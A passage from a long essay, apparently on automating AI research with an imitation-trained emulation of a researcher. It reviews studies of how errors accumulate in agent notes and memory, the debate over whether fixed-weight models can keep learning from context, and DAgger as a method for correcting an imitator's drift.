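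The emulation would rewrite its notes in one language, which is closer to a smaller test in the same study. In that test, the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Factual accuracy fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to slow the loss when text is translated through another language. One was a strict instruction not to add, omit or change anything. The other was a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. With almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, probably because a nearly deterministic model soon reaches a text that it reproduces unchanged. The emulation's notebook would never settle in this way because every session adds something new, so a low temperature would probably protect it less.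 A low temperature would also suppress the original researcher's rarer decisions, so the laboratory should use it for rewriting old entries but not for writing new ones.

These models had seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones would lose facts more slowly. A more recent study, *Lost Before Translation* (2026), also ran chains of 100 steps, then asked people to read either the original or the final text. It concludes that human readers may not notice the changes and may even prefer the final text. The laboratory's staff could therefore read a much-rewritten notebook and think it better than the one it replaced.

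### When a summary replaces the notes

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an abrupt failure called context collapse. A model rewrote an agent's notes in full after each step as the agent worked through AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone and web apps. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite reduced the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved without notes.

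This is a single case, and a simple limit on how much a rewrite may remove would have prevented it. *Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a more general remedy, storing each lesson as a separate item. The model suggests additions and corrections to particular items, and ordinary software merges them into the file. Most updates then add to the notes instead of rewriting them, so an error in one update affects a few items instead of the whole notebook.

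Keeping every old version of the notebook is even easier, and makes any loss reversible. But it helps only if someone notices the loss. If a summary written in session 80 leaves out the sentence "I only tried this on small models", the researcher has no reason to look for it in session 81.

### Copying from stored experience

Agents that do many similar tasks often keep a record of each one. When a new task arrives, software finds the records of the most similar old tasks and shows them to the model as examples. The records stay as the agent wrote them, so nothing is lost, but mistakes in them can spread to new tasks.

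Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared rules for deciding which records to keep. They tested three agents: one that answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one that plans the path of a self-driving car, and one that identifies attacks on a network. Each agent began with the same 100 or 180 examples under every rule. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

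| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks checked against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

An agent that kept a record of every task it attempted did worse than one that added no records. Its accuracy on tasks involving hospital records was 13 per cent, so about 2,000 of the 2,300 task records it added must have been wrong. When the software found an old task very similar to the new one, the agent usually gave a very similar answer, whether or not the old answer was right. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and it explains why bad records do harm and good ones help.

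A repeat of the driving experiment, meant to isolate the effect of errors, used the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's answers with the correct paths. When the agent kept every task, or only those a language model approved, the gap between its own records and the corrected ones widened as the run went on. When only checked records entered the memory, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked better than the corrected ones.

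Deleting old records can also help, but again only with a reliable judge. Xiong and colleagues removed any record that had repeatedly led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when they judged results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model was the judge. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model would judge better and might copy less.

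The emulation would have far fewer records than these agents, and its sessions would rarely be so alike, but it might still copy how it handled an earlier problem. If it treated a failed replication in session 20 as a coding bug, it may retrieve that entry at the next failed replication and look for a bug again.

Retrieval can also return entries that are no longer correct. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) added several kinds of fault to the memories of models from six providers, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. Overall, the faults lowered scores by 18 to 32 percentage points. Outdated entries had the largest measured effect for every provider, at 32 to 58 points, although the study did not test every kind of fault on the same examples. Scoring was automatic, which the paper notes is only a proxy for whether the answers are correct. If an emulation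 withdraws its session 9 claim about the probe in session 70, it should mark the session 9 entry as withdrawn, because a later search may find only that entry.

### Rules that survive their own deletion

An agent can keep records of what happened, or lessons it has drawn from them. Many systems store lessons because they are shorter and easier to apply. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether storing lessons is a good idea.

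Wang and colleagues gave three open models ten rounds of practice on each of three benchmarks, which covered household tasks in a text simulation, online shopping and simple science experiments. They then froze the agents' memory and tested them on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the agents succeeded on 53.5 per cent of tasks when they kept raw records, 49.0 per cent when they kept only lessons, and 49.3 per cent when they kept both. Adding lessons to the records usually lowered the success rate.

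Wang and colleagues propose that the agent keep the raw records but not the lessons. For each new task, it either reads some of the records directly or writes fresh guidance from them and discards it afterwards. This raised average success to 59.9 per cent. In a direct test on two models and two benchmarks, discarding guidance always beat storing it. The difference was 3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on household tasks and 28 points for Llama 4 Scout. With stored guidance, Llama succeeded on 26.7 per cent of household tasks, slightly less than the 29.3 per cent with no memory.

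They also describe how an error can outlast the lesson that contained it, which they call error reproduction. A false rule affects the agent's actions, which go into the records, and the agent may later draw the same false rule from those records even if the original has been deleted. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but associations cannot show that one caused the other.

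In session 14 the emulation wrote that contrast pairs fail, without having tried them. Suppose it then avoids them for 50 sessions, and a technician deletes the claim in session 64. The notebook still holds 50 sessions of work that never used this obvious method. Whoever summarises those sessions next might well conclude that the method is unpromising. Keeping only raw logs would not prevent this, because the logs would contain no experiments with contrast pairs either.

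False entries can also come from what a model learned in training. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the 1990s game *Pokémon Blue*, relying on summaries and lists of goals that it wrote. To get past a thirsty guard, the player has to buy a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake the guard wants tea, which does not exist in the original. The model repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. According to the report, false statements about the game's state could spread through the goals and summaries and take a very long time to remove, a problem it calls context poisoning.

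The game gave the model constant feedback, but failing to find an item does not prove that it doesn't exist. For the second run, the developer told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. The model avoided several such confusions, but may have made less use of what it remembered correctly. The emulation could make a similar mistake by recording a result from another researcher's work as if it applied to its own models.

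### When notes help

Notes improve performance in many of the same studies. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents with no memory succeeded on an average of 40.6 per cent of tasks. Agents with stored lessons and agents with raw records both did better than this in all nine combinations. Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes comments on its own attempts and reads them later, averaged 52.9 per cent. The harm from stored lessons is mostly that they do worse than a better kind of memory, although Llama's result on household tasks is an exception.

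Research reports can also help. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), Schmidgall and Moor gave AI agents a shared server where they could publish papers and read earlier ones. The agents looked for prompting techniques that would improve GPT-4o mini's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems. By building on earlier papers, they raised it from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent. Agents without access to those papers stopped improving the score at about 74 per cent.

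An obvious explanation is that notes help when something outside the model measures success. The AgentRxiv agents could run each technique and see the score, so a paper that recommended a useless one would not mislead them for long. The best evidence for this explanation is the study by Xiong and colleagues, because it changed only the rule for what to store. On hospital records, storing everything reduced accuracy by 4 points, while storing only what matched the correct answers raised it by 22. *Agentic Context Engineering* also reports that its method can reduce performance when it has neither correct answers nor reliable results from running code.

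But an outside measure is not always necessary. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes agents that judge their own success, then write down general strategies from their successes and failures. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised three models' success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points compared with having no memory. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, relying on a language model's approval also nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, though it worsened results on driving. A judge that is often wrong can still improve the notes if it rejects bad entries more often than good ones.

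An outside measure is not always sufficient either. Wang and colleagues' agents knew the outcome of every practice task, whether they stored records or lessons, and they still did worse with lessons. The outcome showed whether the agent had completed the task, but not whether it had drawn the right lesson. An experiment in the research loop has the same limitation. If a probe performs well, that is a reason to use it again, but the emulation's explanation of why it worked may still be false.

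Repetition probably matters too, because a website agent may use the same strategy dozens of times, and a bad one soon causes visible failures. The emulation, however, chooses a definition once and builds on it for months. Much of its notebook therefore has neither a score nor the repeated use that might substitute for one.

Where a score exists, using it to filter the notebook makes the emulation less faithful, because the filter would also remove failures that the original researcher would have kept and learned from.

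### Whole research projects

Few studies examine AI systems that conduct a complete investigation from their own notes. Kosmos, which Mitchener and colleagues described in 2025, comes close to doing this. It runs for up to 12 hours on a scientist's dataset, alternating between data analysis and reading the literature. Its parts share a continually updated record of their findings, and each new round of work starts from this record.

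Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for statements from the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for statements that combined findings into an interpretation.

This is roughly what we would expect if interpretations inherited errors from their premises. If a conclusion depends on three statements, each with an independent 0.85 probability of being true, all three will be true only 61 per cent of the time. But interpretation is also harder than analysis, so Kosmos might have done as badly with perfect premises. The accuracy figures do not separate inherited errors from errors Kosmos made at the last step.

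The system's users gave a more favourable account, reporting that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to 20 cycles. If errors in the shared record had been building up quickly, later cycles should have produced fewer. But this is the users' own judgement, and 20 cycles are only a tenth of the 200 sessions in the running example.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, used a more demanding standard. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a rejection does not establish the cause, since a poor result can come from a misleading early note, a weak choice of experiment,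 or bad judgement about what would count as an answer.

A laboratory could test whether an earlier entry caused a failure by copying the notebook at the point where the entry appears, correcting the entry in one copy, and continuing from both. If the emulation's false claim about the probe in session 9 caused the failure, runs from the corrected copy should succeed more often. Serval used a simple version of this method when it altered one value in a model's ledger. A research project would need many runs from each copy, because even runs from the same notebook differ. With 20 sessions per run and ten runs from each copy, testing one entry would take 400 sessions, twice the length of the original project.

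### Distance from a particular person

These experiments score a model's work against a correct answer, an expert's assessment or an earlier version of the same document. A notebook could score well on all of these and still differ increasingly from what the original researcher would have written. A summary might preserve every result but leave out her remark that she doesn't trust one of them. Over many rewrites, the text might take on the model's usual tone and sense of what is important. The attractors in the telephone experiments make this plausible, but those studies measured properties such as positivity and length, not research judgement.

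*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares models' writing with the record of one person's life. Models wrote autobiographical scenes from a template, some example days and a quotation for each day. Raters checked the scenes for 60 sampled days against the record, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed this check on all 60. When GPT-5.4 also received relevant excerpts from the person's own documents, with instructions to use only what they supported and to acknowledge gaps in its information, it still failed on 50 of the 60 days.

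The result shows how readily a model invents details about a particular person, even when it has some of the evidence. But the task asked for events that the models mostly could not have known about, and the scenes did not build on one another. The task doesn't measure whether a model would make the same decisions as that person, or how the model's accuracy would change over many sessions.

A laboratory could measure a small part of this directly by giving the original researcher ten consecutive entries from the emulation's notebook and asking her for the one-page summary she would want to read the next morning. The emulation would summarise the same entries, and a reader could compare which results, doubts and plans each summary kept. After allowing for variation among her own summaries, this would measure how much a single rewrite by the emulation differs from hers. It would not measure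 how those differences accumulate, because each later summary would start from a notebook that earlier summaries had already changed.

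## What the original would have learned that the notebook does not carry

An emulation can diverge from the original even if every entry in its notebook is correct. Suppose the researcher in the running example worked through the 200 sessions herself. By session 120 she would have spent about half a year studying the internal activity of language models. She would understand at a glance a plot that once took her an afternoon, and she might notice that two planned experiments measure the same thing. The emulation's weights stay fixed, so it can change only through what it reads.

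O(e | n) does not capture this difference, because it describes the original reading the notebook for the first time. An emulation could match O exactly in every session, write only true statements, and still fall behind the researcher who had lived through the work.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A model that has discussed a topic in one conversation retains nothing of it in the next. A notebook can supply the missing memory, but people disagree about whether it can also let the model keep improving.

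### Copying someone who is learning

In March 2026 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that notes can't replace learning. Notes can record information, such as which experiments have already failed. But learning also gives people new ways to think about a problem, and Byrnes doubts that notes can substitute for these. In his example, no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she could become after 20 years in a field.

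Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it plays. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, learns to predict the program's moves from the first million steps, and then the transformer's weights stay fixed. Byrnes accepts that the transformer can copy the program's skill at a given moment, but he doesn't believe it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the program would.

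The program improves by applying an update rule millions of times, and each change builds on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce these updates in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would find the update rule and run it. A real transformer can only learn the closest approximation it can compute, which is an extreme case of a model class that does not contain the expert. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates do is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

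Byrnes applies this to people too. A language model may imitate someone well today, and may also imitate the same person after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training text covers. But he thinks it cannot imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would extend to years spent creating a new field. He makes an exception for very short periods, because there is evidence that a transformer's activations can imitate a few steps of weight updates.

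Some researchers have tried to train transformers on records of other programs learning. Byrnes proposes testing this by ending the records before the teacher reaches its best performance and seeing whether the student goes on to surpass it. One commenter thought a published graph showed this, but later agreed they had misread it. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network on 50-step records of a standard strategy for slot-machine problems, and reported that it kept learning successfully up to step 100. That is real extrapolation, but the strategy only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, whereas a researcher's learning is much harder to summarise.

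### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's best-known illustration is a thought experiment about a language model trained on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context, the text it can read while answering, but its weights don't change. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

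Byrnes thinks that understanding linear algebra from scratch takes more sequential steps than a transformer can perform in one pass, because the concepts depend on each other. To understand an eigenvector, a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, a reader has to know what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix, and before that what a matrix is. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A longer text therefore gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps.

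He argues that writing notes doesn't help because the model reads them with the same weights. A model that can't understand the textbook can't understand its own notes on it. He expects the same failure even if the model also receives the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century. A human student with the same books would make progress over weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies. Even if she could send her finished notes back to herself at the start, she would still need weeks to learn what they meant.

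This also affects the proposal to simulate a researcher who wakes each day with a written record but no memory. If a group of ideas takes three weeks to learn and each session lasts a day, the real researcher would never master them under those conditions, and neither would a perfect emulation of her.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, but he points to indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts. Models have more trouble with unusual private codebases than with common programming tasks. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the weaker claim that models learn less well from context than from training. The reports about original work may be out of date.

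### Can the model explain new ideas to itself?

The most detailed reply came from a commenter who agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning. Writing removes the limit on sequential steps, because every token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation, and use that explanation when it turns to eigenvectors.

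The commenter also argued that stored activations can substitute for updated weights. A transformer stores activations for each token it reads and can use them when processing later tokens. By the end of a good explanation, those activations might contain a usable representation of the new concept. Using that representation to compute the next token might have much the same effect as having learned the concept in training. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit its early layers, to try several versions, and to look for another passage when it can't interpret one.

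Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain such explanations, including that a matrix represents a linear transformation. He doubts that any text could teach eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that knows no linear algebra. Another reader pointed out that the early layers can use only the early layers' results for previous tokens, which contain little of the deeper processing. A late layer's results can reach them only through the choice of a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token notebook entry carries at most about 2 kilobytes. The first commenter accepted this description but thought models might still manage.

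So the two sides mostly disagree about whether a good enough explanation can exist. That may depend on how many new concepts build on one another. Suppose each concept's definition mentions the previous concept three times. Spelling out the first new concept in familiar terms takes three phrases, the fifth takes 243, and the eighth takes 6,561. The emulation could replace each new term with its definition if there were only one or two levels, but with eight it would have to think in the new terms.

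The commenter also argues that much research may need few new concepts, which would avoid this problem. Many improvements in AI research still require little beyond the well-developed ideas of statistics, machine learning and theoretical computer science. Most of the work on the insincere model could be of this kind. Even if the emulation needed a new measure, such as the layer after which the model's answer stops changing, one sentence would explain it. The argument is less reassuring for the question of what "worked out internally" should mean, because the existing concepts may be holding researchers back.

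Both sides also agree that a single pass has a limited number of sequential steps, that models in early 2026 learned poorly from context, and that a model is unlikely to learn continual learning by imitating people who leave no written trace of how they learn. Byrnes thinks such traces wouldn't help. The commenter thinks further scaling could plausibly be enough, though automating AI research may first require other learning algorithms. A third participant disagreed with Byrnes about the cause of the limit, attributing it to the transformer's design. On this view, the limit would remain under any training method, but a network with the right kind of recurrent memory might escape it.

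Some measurements support the shared view of current models. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from a supplied text, and the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of them. Newer models may do much better. *Context-CoT* (2026) trained models on synthetic examples of reasoning from unfamiliar texts and reports consistent gains, with the largest on tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge. The skill is therefore at least partly trainable, as the commenter expected. We can't infer from either result how well models would learn a subject as interconnected as linear algebra.

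### Training the emulation on its own notes

If fixed weights are the problem, the laboratory could change them during the run. Byrnes had already discussed this with another alignment researcher, Cole Wyeth. Wyeth had proposed a plan in which a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI system, imitation learning turns the pair into a single successor, and the process repeats. Byrnes objected that the successor would lose the person's ability to keep learning.

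Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. He imagined training it to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then training a transformer on the full record of its improvement. He said that the transformer, with its weights fixed, could not continue the improvement to 3500. Wyeth agreed that this would fail with present methods, but expected future imitation learning to succeed, because a good enough imitation of a learner should also learn.

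Byrnes answered that adding a separate learning method would undermine the safety argument for imitation. For example, an agent that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind to them if it then trains further to increase its score. Wyeth said he meant instead a system whose only objective is to imitate people, including the way they learn.

In reply to Byrnes's essay, Wyeth wrote that he too had long doubted that learning from context would be enough, but that taking this view too simply had made his predictions worse. He now leaned weakly toward betting that fine-tuning a finished model (training it further) from time to time on its own reasoning, perhaps with slightly cleverer methods, would be enough for continual learning. Byrnes counts such a system as a real continual learner because its weights change, but he doubts that language models in a closed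 loop could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader mentioned a recent success in mathematics, Byrnes pointed out that the system involved had used a proof assistant to check which proofs were valid.

They agreed that long imitation is difficult even if the learning problem can be solved. Wyeth noted that imitating a person faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard, and that nobody knows what the right behaviour would be, since no human has lived that long.

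Now suppose the laboratory fine-tunes the emulation after every 20 sessions on the entries from those sessions. The run then has ten policies, M₀ to M₉, instead of a single policy M, and each after the first trains on the entries its predecessor wrote. The training objective is still imitation, but the demonstrator is now the emulation instead of the original.

If the laboratory trains M₁ to reproduce all of M₀'s entries from the same notebooks, there is on average nothing to learn, because no model has a lower average logarithmic loss on text drawn from M₀ than M₀ itself. Training can add something if the entries include experimental results, if somebody selects the better entries, or if the model learns to do without the notebook what it previously did with the notebook in view.

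Chance also has lasting effects. Suppose the original checks an old result in one session out of ten, and M₀ has the same habit. The chance that none of the first 20 entries contains such a check is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If that happens and M₁ adopts the frequencies in those entries, the habit is permanently lost. With enough rounds of fine-tuning, the habit will either disappear or spread to every session. Its expected frequency stays at 10 per cent, so the chance that it eventually disappears is 90 per cent.

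Real fine-tuning usually moves a model less than this. The laboratory could also include the original's own records in each round, which would pull the frequency back towards hers. But her records contain nothing about the new problem, so they would not correct the false claim about the probe from session 9.

A technician can withdraw that claim while it is only in the notebook. After fine-tuning, the emulation may repeat it even when the notebook is blank. Training may also separate the claim from any label marking it as a guess. The laboratory could return to an earlier set of weights, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since. Any earlier comparison between M₀ and the original would also be weak evidence about M₅, so the original would have to answer new queries after each round.

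Even true notes may be poor training material if the emulation doesn't yet understand the ideas in them. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained a model on documents that presuppose knowledge it partly lacked. Adding synthetic textbooks on the missing foundations substantially improved learning, and helped more with inference than with recalling facts. Adding cited works helped more with facts, though perhaps partly because they mentioned the tested facts more often. A new concept has no such textbooks unless the emulation writes them. Without that material, fine-tuning on the notebook might teach the emulation to repeat the notebook's conclusions before it can reason with them.

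### Holding out a body of knowledge

The linear algebra experiment would test the dispute most directly, given suitable comparisons. A laboratory would train two otherwise similar models, one with linear algebra and one without. The second model would then receive the textbooks and plenty of room to write, while its weights stayed fixed. If it answered questions that the books don't answer nearly as well as the first model did, Byrnes's prediction would be wrong.

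A failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded if reinforcement learning had first taught it to learn from books. To test this, the laboratory could hold out several other subjects, train the model to learn those from context, and only then give it linear algebra. Fine-tuning a copy on the same textbooks would show whether the model needs to change its weights to learn the subject. If that copy also failed, the books might contain too little text.

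There is no known published attempt at this exact experiment. It would be expensive, and linear algebra is used so widely in physics, statistics and computing that removing it would leave large gaps in those fields too. Holding out knowledge by cutoff date is easier, but the date would have to be before the middle of the nineteenth century to exclude matrices.

The nearest attempt concerns computer programming. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text. They gave models of this kind some example Python programs, then asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The pre-1931 models did far worse than models with the same architecture trained on web text, which includes code. They improved slowly with scale, but every correct program was either a single simple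 line or a small change to an example. In the best case shown, a model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Byrnes would expect this result, but it does not settle the matter. The models saw a few examples instead of a textbook, and even the largest is far weaker than a current flagship model. The commenter, too, would predict the slow improvement with scale.

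The holdout was also imperfect. Levine and colleagues found that their model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, so some later text had got into its training data. Researchers often check for such leaks by measuring how much worse a model predicts text from after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that bits per byte rise by 41 per cent on such text for the basic version of talkie, and by 19 to 40 per cent for several other historical models. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, warns that an increase does not prove that a cutoff worked. Even for a model whose training data included the test text, surprisal on later events rose by 9 per cent relative to a modern model.

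Other experiments test whether models can discover something instead of learning it from a book. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained by reinforcement learning to explain why the physics of its time fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so success would not show what a notebook can do. The experiment also relied on people who knew the later physics to choose the observations, and the emulation would have no such guidance.

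In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove well-known algorithms from models, then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and the ones they reinvented tended to be simple. Because the removal may have been incomplete, Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit. Inventing an algorithm is also harder than understanding one from a book.

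For an emulation, a smaller experiment would be more informative. The original could keep dated notes while learning or developing an idea newer than all of the model's training data. The laboratory would give the emulation her notes up to several dates and compare its next entries with hers, allowing for her own variation. If the emulation matched her in the first week but fell behind by the sixth, its own earlier mistakes could not be the cause, because it was working from her notes.

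## DAgger: training on corrections to the learner's own path

The original's records don't show how she would continue the emulation's more unusual notebooks, so the laboratory could show her some and ask. But training on her answers changes the emulation's behavior, so its next run produces different notebooks, which her answers may not cover.

### A separate policy for every session

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell avoided this problem with forward training, which trains one policy for each step. In the research loop, the laboratory would first collect the original's entries for the blank notebook and train a policy for session 1 only. It would run that policy many times to get one-entry notebooks, ask her for the next entry in each, and train another policy for session 2. These two policies would produce the notebooks for session 3, and so on up to session 200.

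The policies have to be separate because the notebooks at session 50 depend on everything written in sessions 1 to 49. With a single policy, training for session 50 might also change what it writes in session 3, and the notebooks already collected would no longer match those a run produces. Forward training never changes a finished policy, so each new one learns from the kinds of notebook it will be given in a run, and its error rate in training is a fair guide to its error rate there. The extra loss grows only linearly with the number of sessions if the original researcher can recover quickly from a wrong entry.

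But a run of 200 sessions needs 200 policies, trained one after another, and the laboratory can't stop training early because the run needs all of them. Ross and colleagues consider this impractical when the horizon is long or undefined, and nobody knows in advance how many sessions a research problem will take. The original would also have to repeat many demonstrations, such as showing the policy for session 50 how to abandon a failing approach and then showing the policy for session 51 the same thing.

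### The DAgger loop

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy instead. Ross and colleagues published it in 2011. In the research loop it would work like this:

1. Train the emulation on the original's own records.
2. Run it on the problem, saving the notebook as it stood before each session.
3. Show her the saved notebooks and record the entry that she would write in each.
4. Add these pairs of notebook and entry to all the earlier training data.
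5. Retrain the emulation on the whole collection.
6. Go back to step 2. After the last round, keep the version that agreed with her most often in its own runs.

The original's answers in step 3 don't affect the run that produced the notebooks. That run continued with the emulation's entries, so it produced notebooks that she would not have.

Early versions of the emulation may make mistakes that later versions avoid, so some of her answers about those mistakes will be wasted. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, as long as the expert's average share goes to zero over many rounds.

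In the earlier example with approaches A and B, the emulation wrongly stays with B in one run out of five, so it loses an average of 40 of the 200 sessions per run. Over ten runs, it has an 89 per cent chance of reaching B at least once. If the original's answers then teach the emulation to switch back to A as she would, a run that starts with B loses one session instead of 200. The average loss falls from 40 sessions to 0.2, even if the emulation still starts with B as often.

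### What the guarantee requires

Let N be the number of rounds and Mᵢ the version of the emulation that runs in round i. Write ℓᵢ(M) for the rate at which a policy M disagrees with the original on the notebooks that Mᵢ produced. The training procedure has no regret if

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(Mᵢ) − min_M (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(M) ≤ γ_N

where γ_N goes to zero as N grows. The first average is the error that the successive versions actually made, each on its own notebooks. The minimum is the error that the best single policy would have made on all those notebooks, chosen with hindsight. Call this minimum ε_N.

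The smallest of N numbers is never larger than their average, so at least one version disagrees with the original researcher at a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on the notebooks it produces. This rate is the ε′ in the linear bound on extra cost, uTε′, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong entry can cause if she takes over afterwards. That version's extra cost is therefore guaranteed to be at most uT(ε_N + γ_N).

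Regret comes from online learning, where a learner has to choose a policy before it sees the data that will test it. DAgger fits because nobody knows which notebooks the next version will produce. Retraining on everything collected so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped as a function of the policy. Training on only the newest notebooks has no such guarantee. If the notebooks alternated between approaches A and B from round to round, the emulation might keep forgetting one approach while training on the other.

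With a strongly convex loss, γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so after about uT rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, it adds at most a constant to the extra cost. With u = 5 and T = 200, this is on the order of 1,000 rounds, assuming unlimited runs in each round. If the laboratory can do only a few runs per round, the proof requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T², or a million here before constants. These numbers are sufficient for the guarantee, but DAgger may work with far fewer rounds.

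A large neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this theorem doesn't ensure that retraining an emulation has no regret. Low regret doesn't help if no policy that training can produce matches the original on all the collected notebooks, since ε_N is then large. The bound also doesn't show that corrections work better than the same number of complete demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case they need not.

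### A kart that stopped falling off

One of the first tests used Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to choose the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

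With behaviour cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. SMILe, an earlier method from 2010 that gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of trained policies, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five images a second, 15 laps amount to about 50 minutes of steering.

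The same paper describes a similar problem in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A controller trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its records contained no examples of what to do right next to one. Similarly, a good researcher's papers may contain few recoveries partly because she avoids many dead ends early.

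### One round with the original researcher

Suppose the emulation has finished a run of 200 sessions and the laboratory has saved every notebook. Asking the original researcher about all 200 would take most of a working year, so the laboratory picks a few sessions at random. Because the choice is random, her average rate of disagreement with the emulation on these sessions is an unbiased estimate of the rate over the whole run. One of them is session 47.

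By then the notebook holds fifteen entries on an approach that the original researcher would have abandoned if she had seen the result of the experiment the emulation cancelled in session 31.

The laboratory gives her the notebook of 46 entries and asks her to work for one session as if the notebook were her own. It doesn't show her what the emulation wrote next, because that might influence her. She notices the cancelled experiment, runs it, and writes an entry that reports the failure and proposes dropping the approach. The emulation's entry for session 47 had proposed another variation on the approach.

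The trainer pairs the 46-entry notebook with her new entry and retrains the emulation on this pair, the others from this round, and all the earlier records. Training raises the probability of her entry, given the notebook. The emulation's own 46 entries serve only as input, so it isn't trained to write them again. The next run starts from a blank notebook. The emulation may cancel the same experiment again in session 31, but it is now more likely to go back and run it. Ideally it also learns to go back to other experiments it cancelled too soon, though one example may not be enough for that.

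She is reading this notebook for the first time, so her entry, unlike her old notes, doesn't draw on memories the emulation lacks. It is therefore a sample from O(e | n).

How much a query teaches the emulation depends on the session. In the earlier example, she read the notebook of session 90 and wrote the same paragraph as the emulation, so a query there would have taught it nothing new about the cancelled experiment, even though the run was much further off course than at session 47. DAgger trains the emulation to continue a notebook as she would, and she may continue a bad one. If she finds the definition from session 5 reasonable, for instance, her answers will teach the emulation to keep using it.

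### When some disagreements cost more than others

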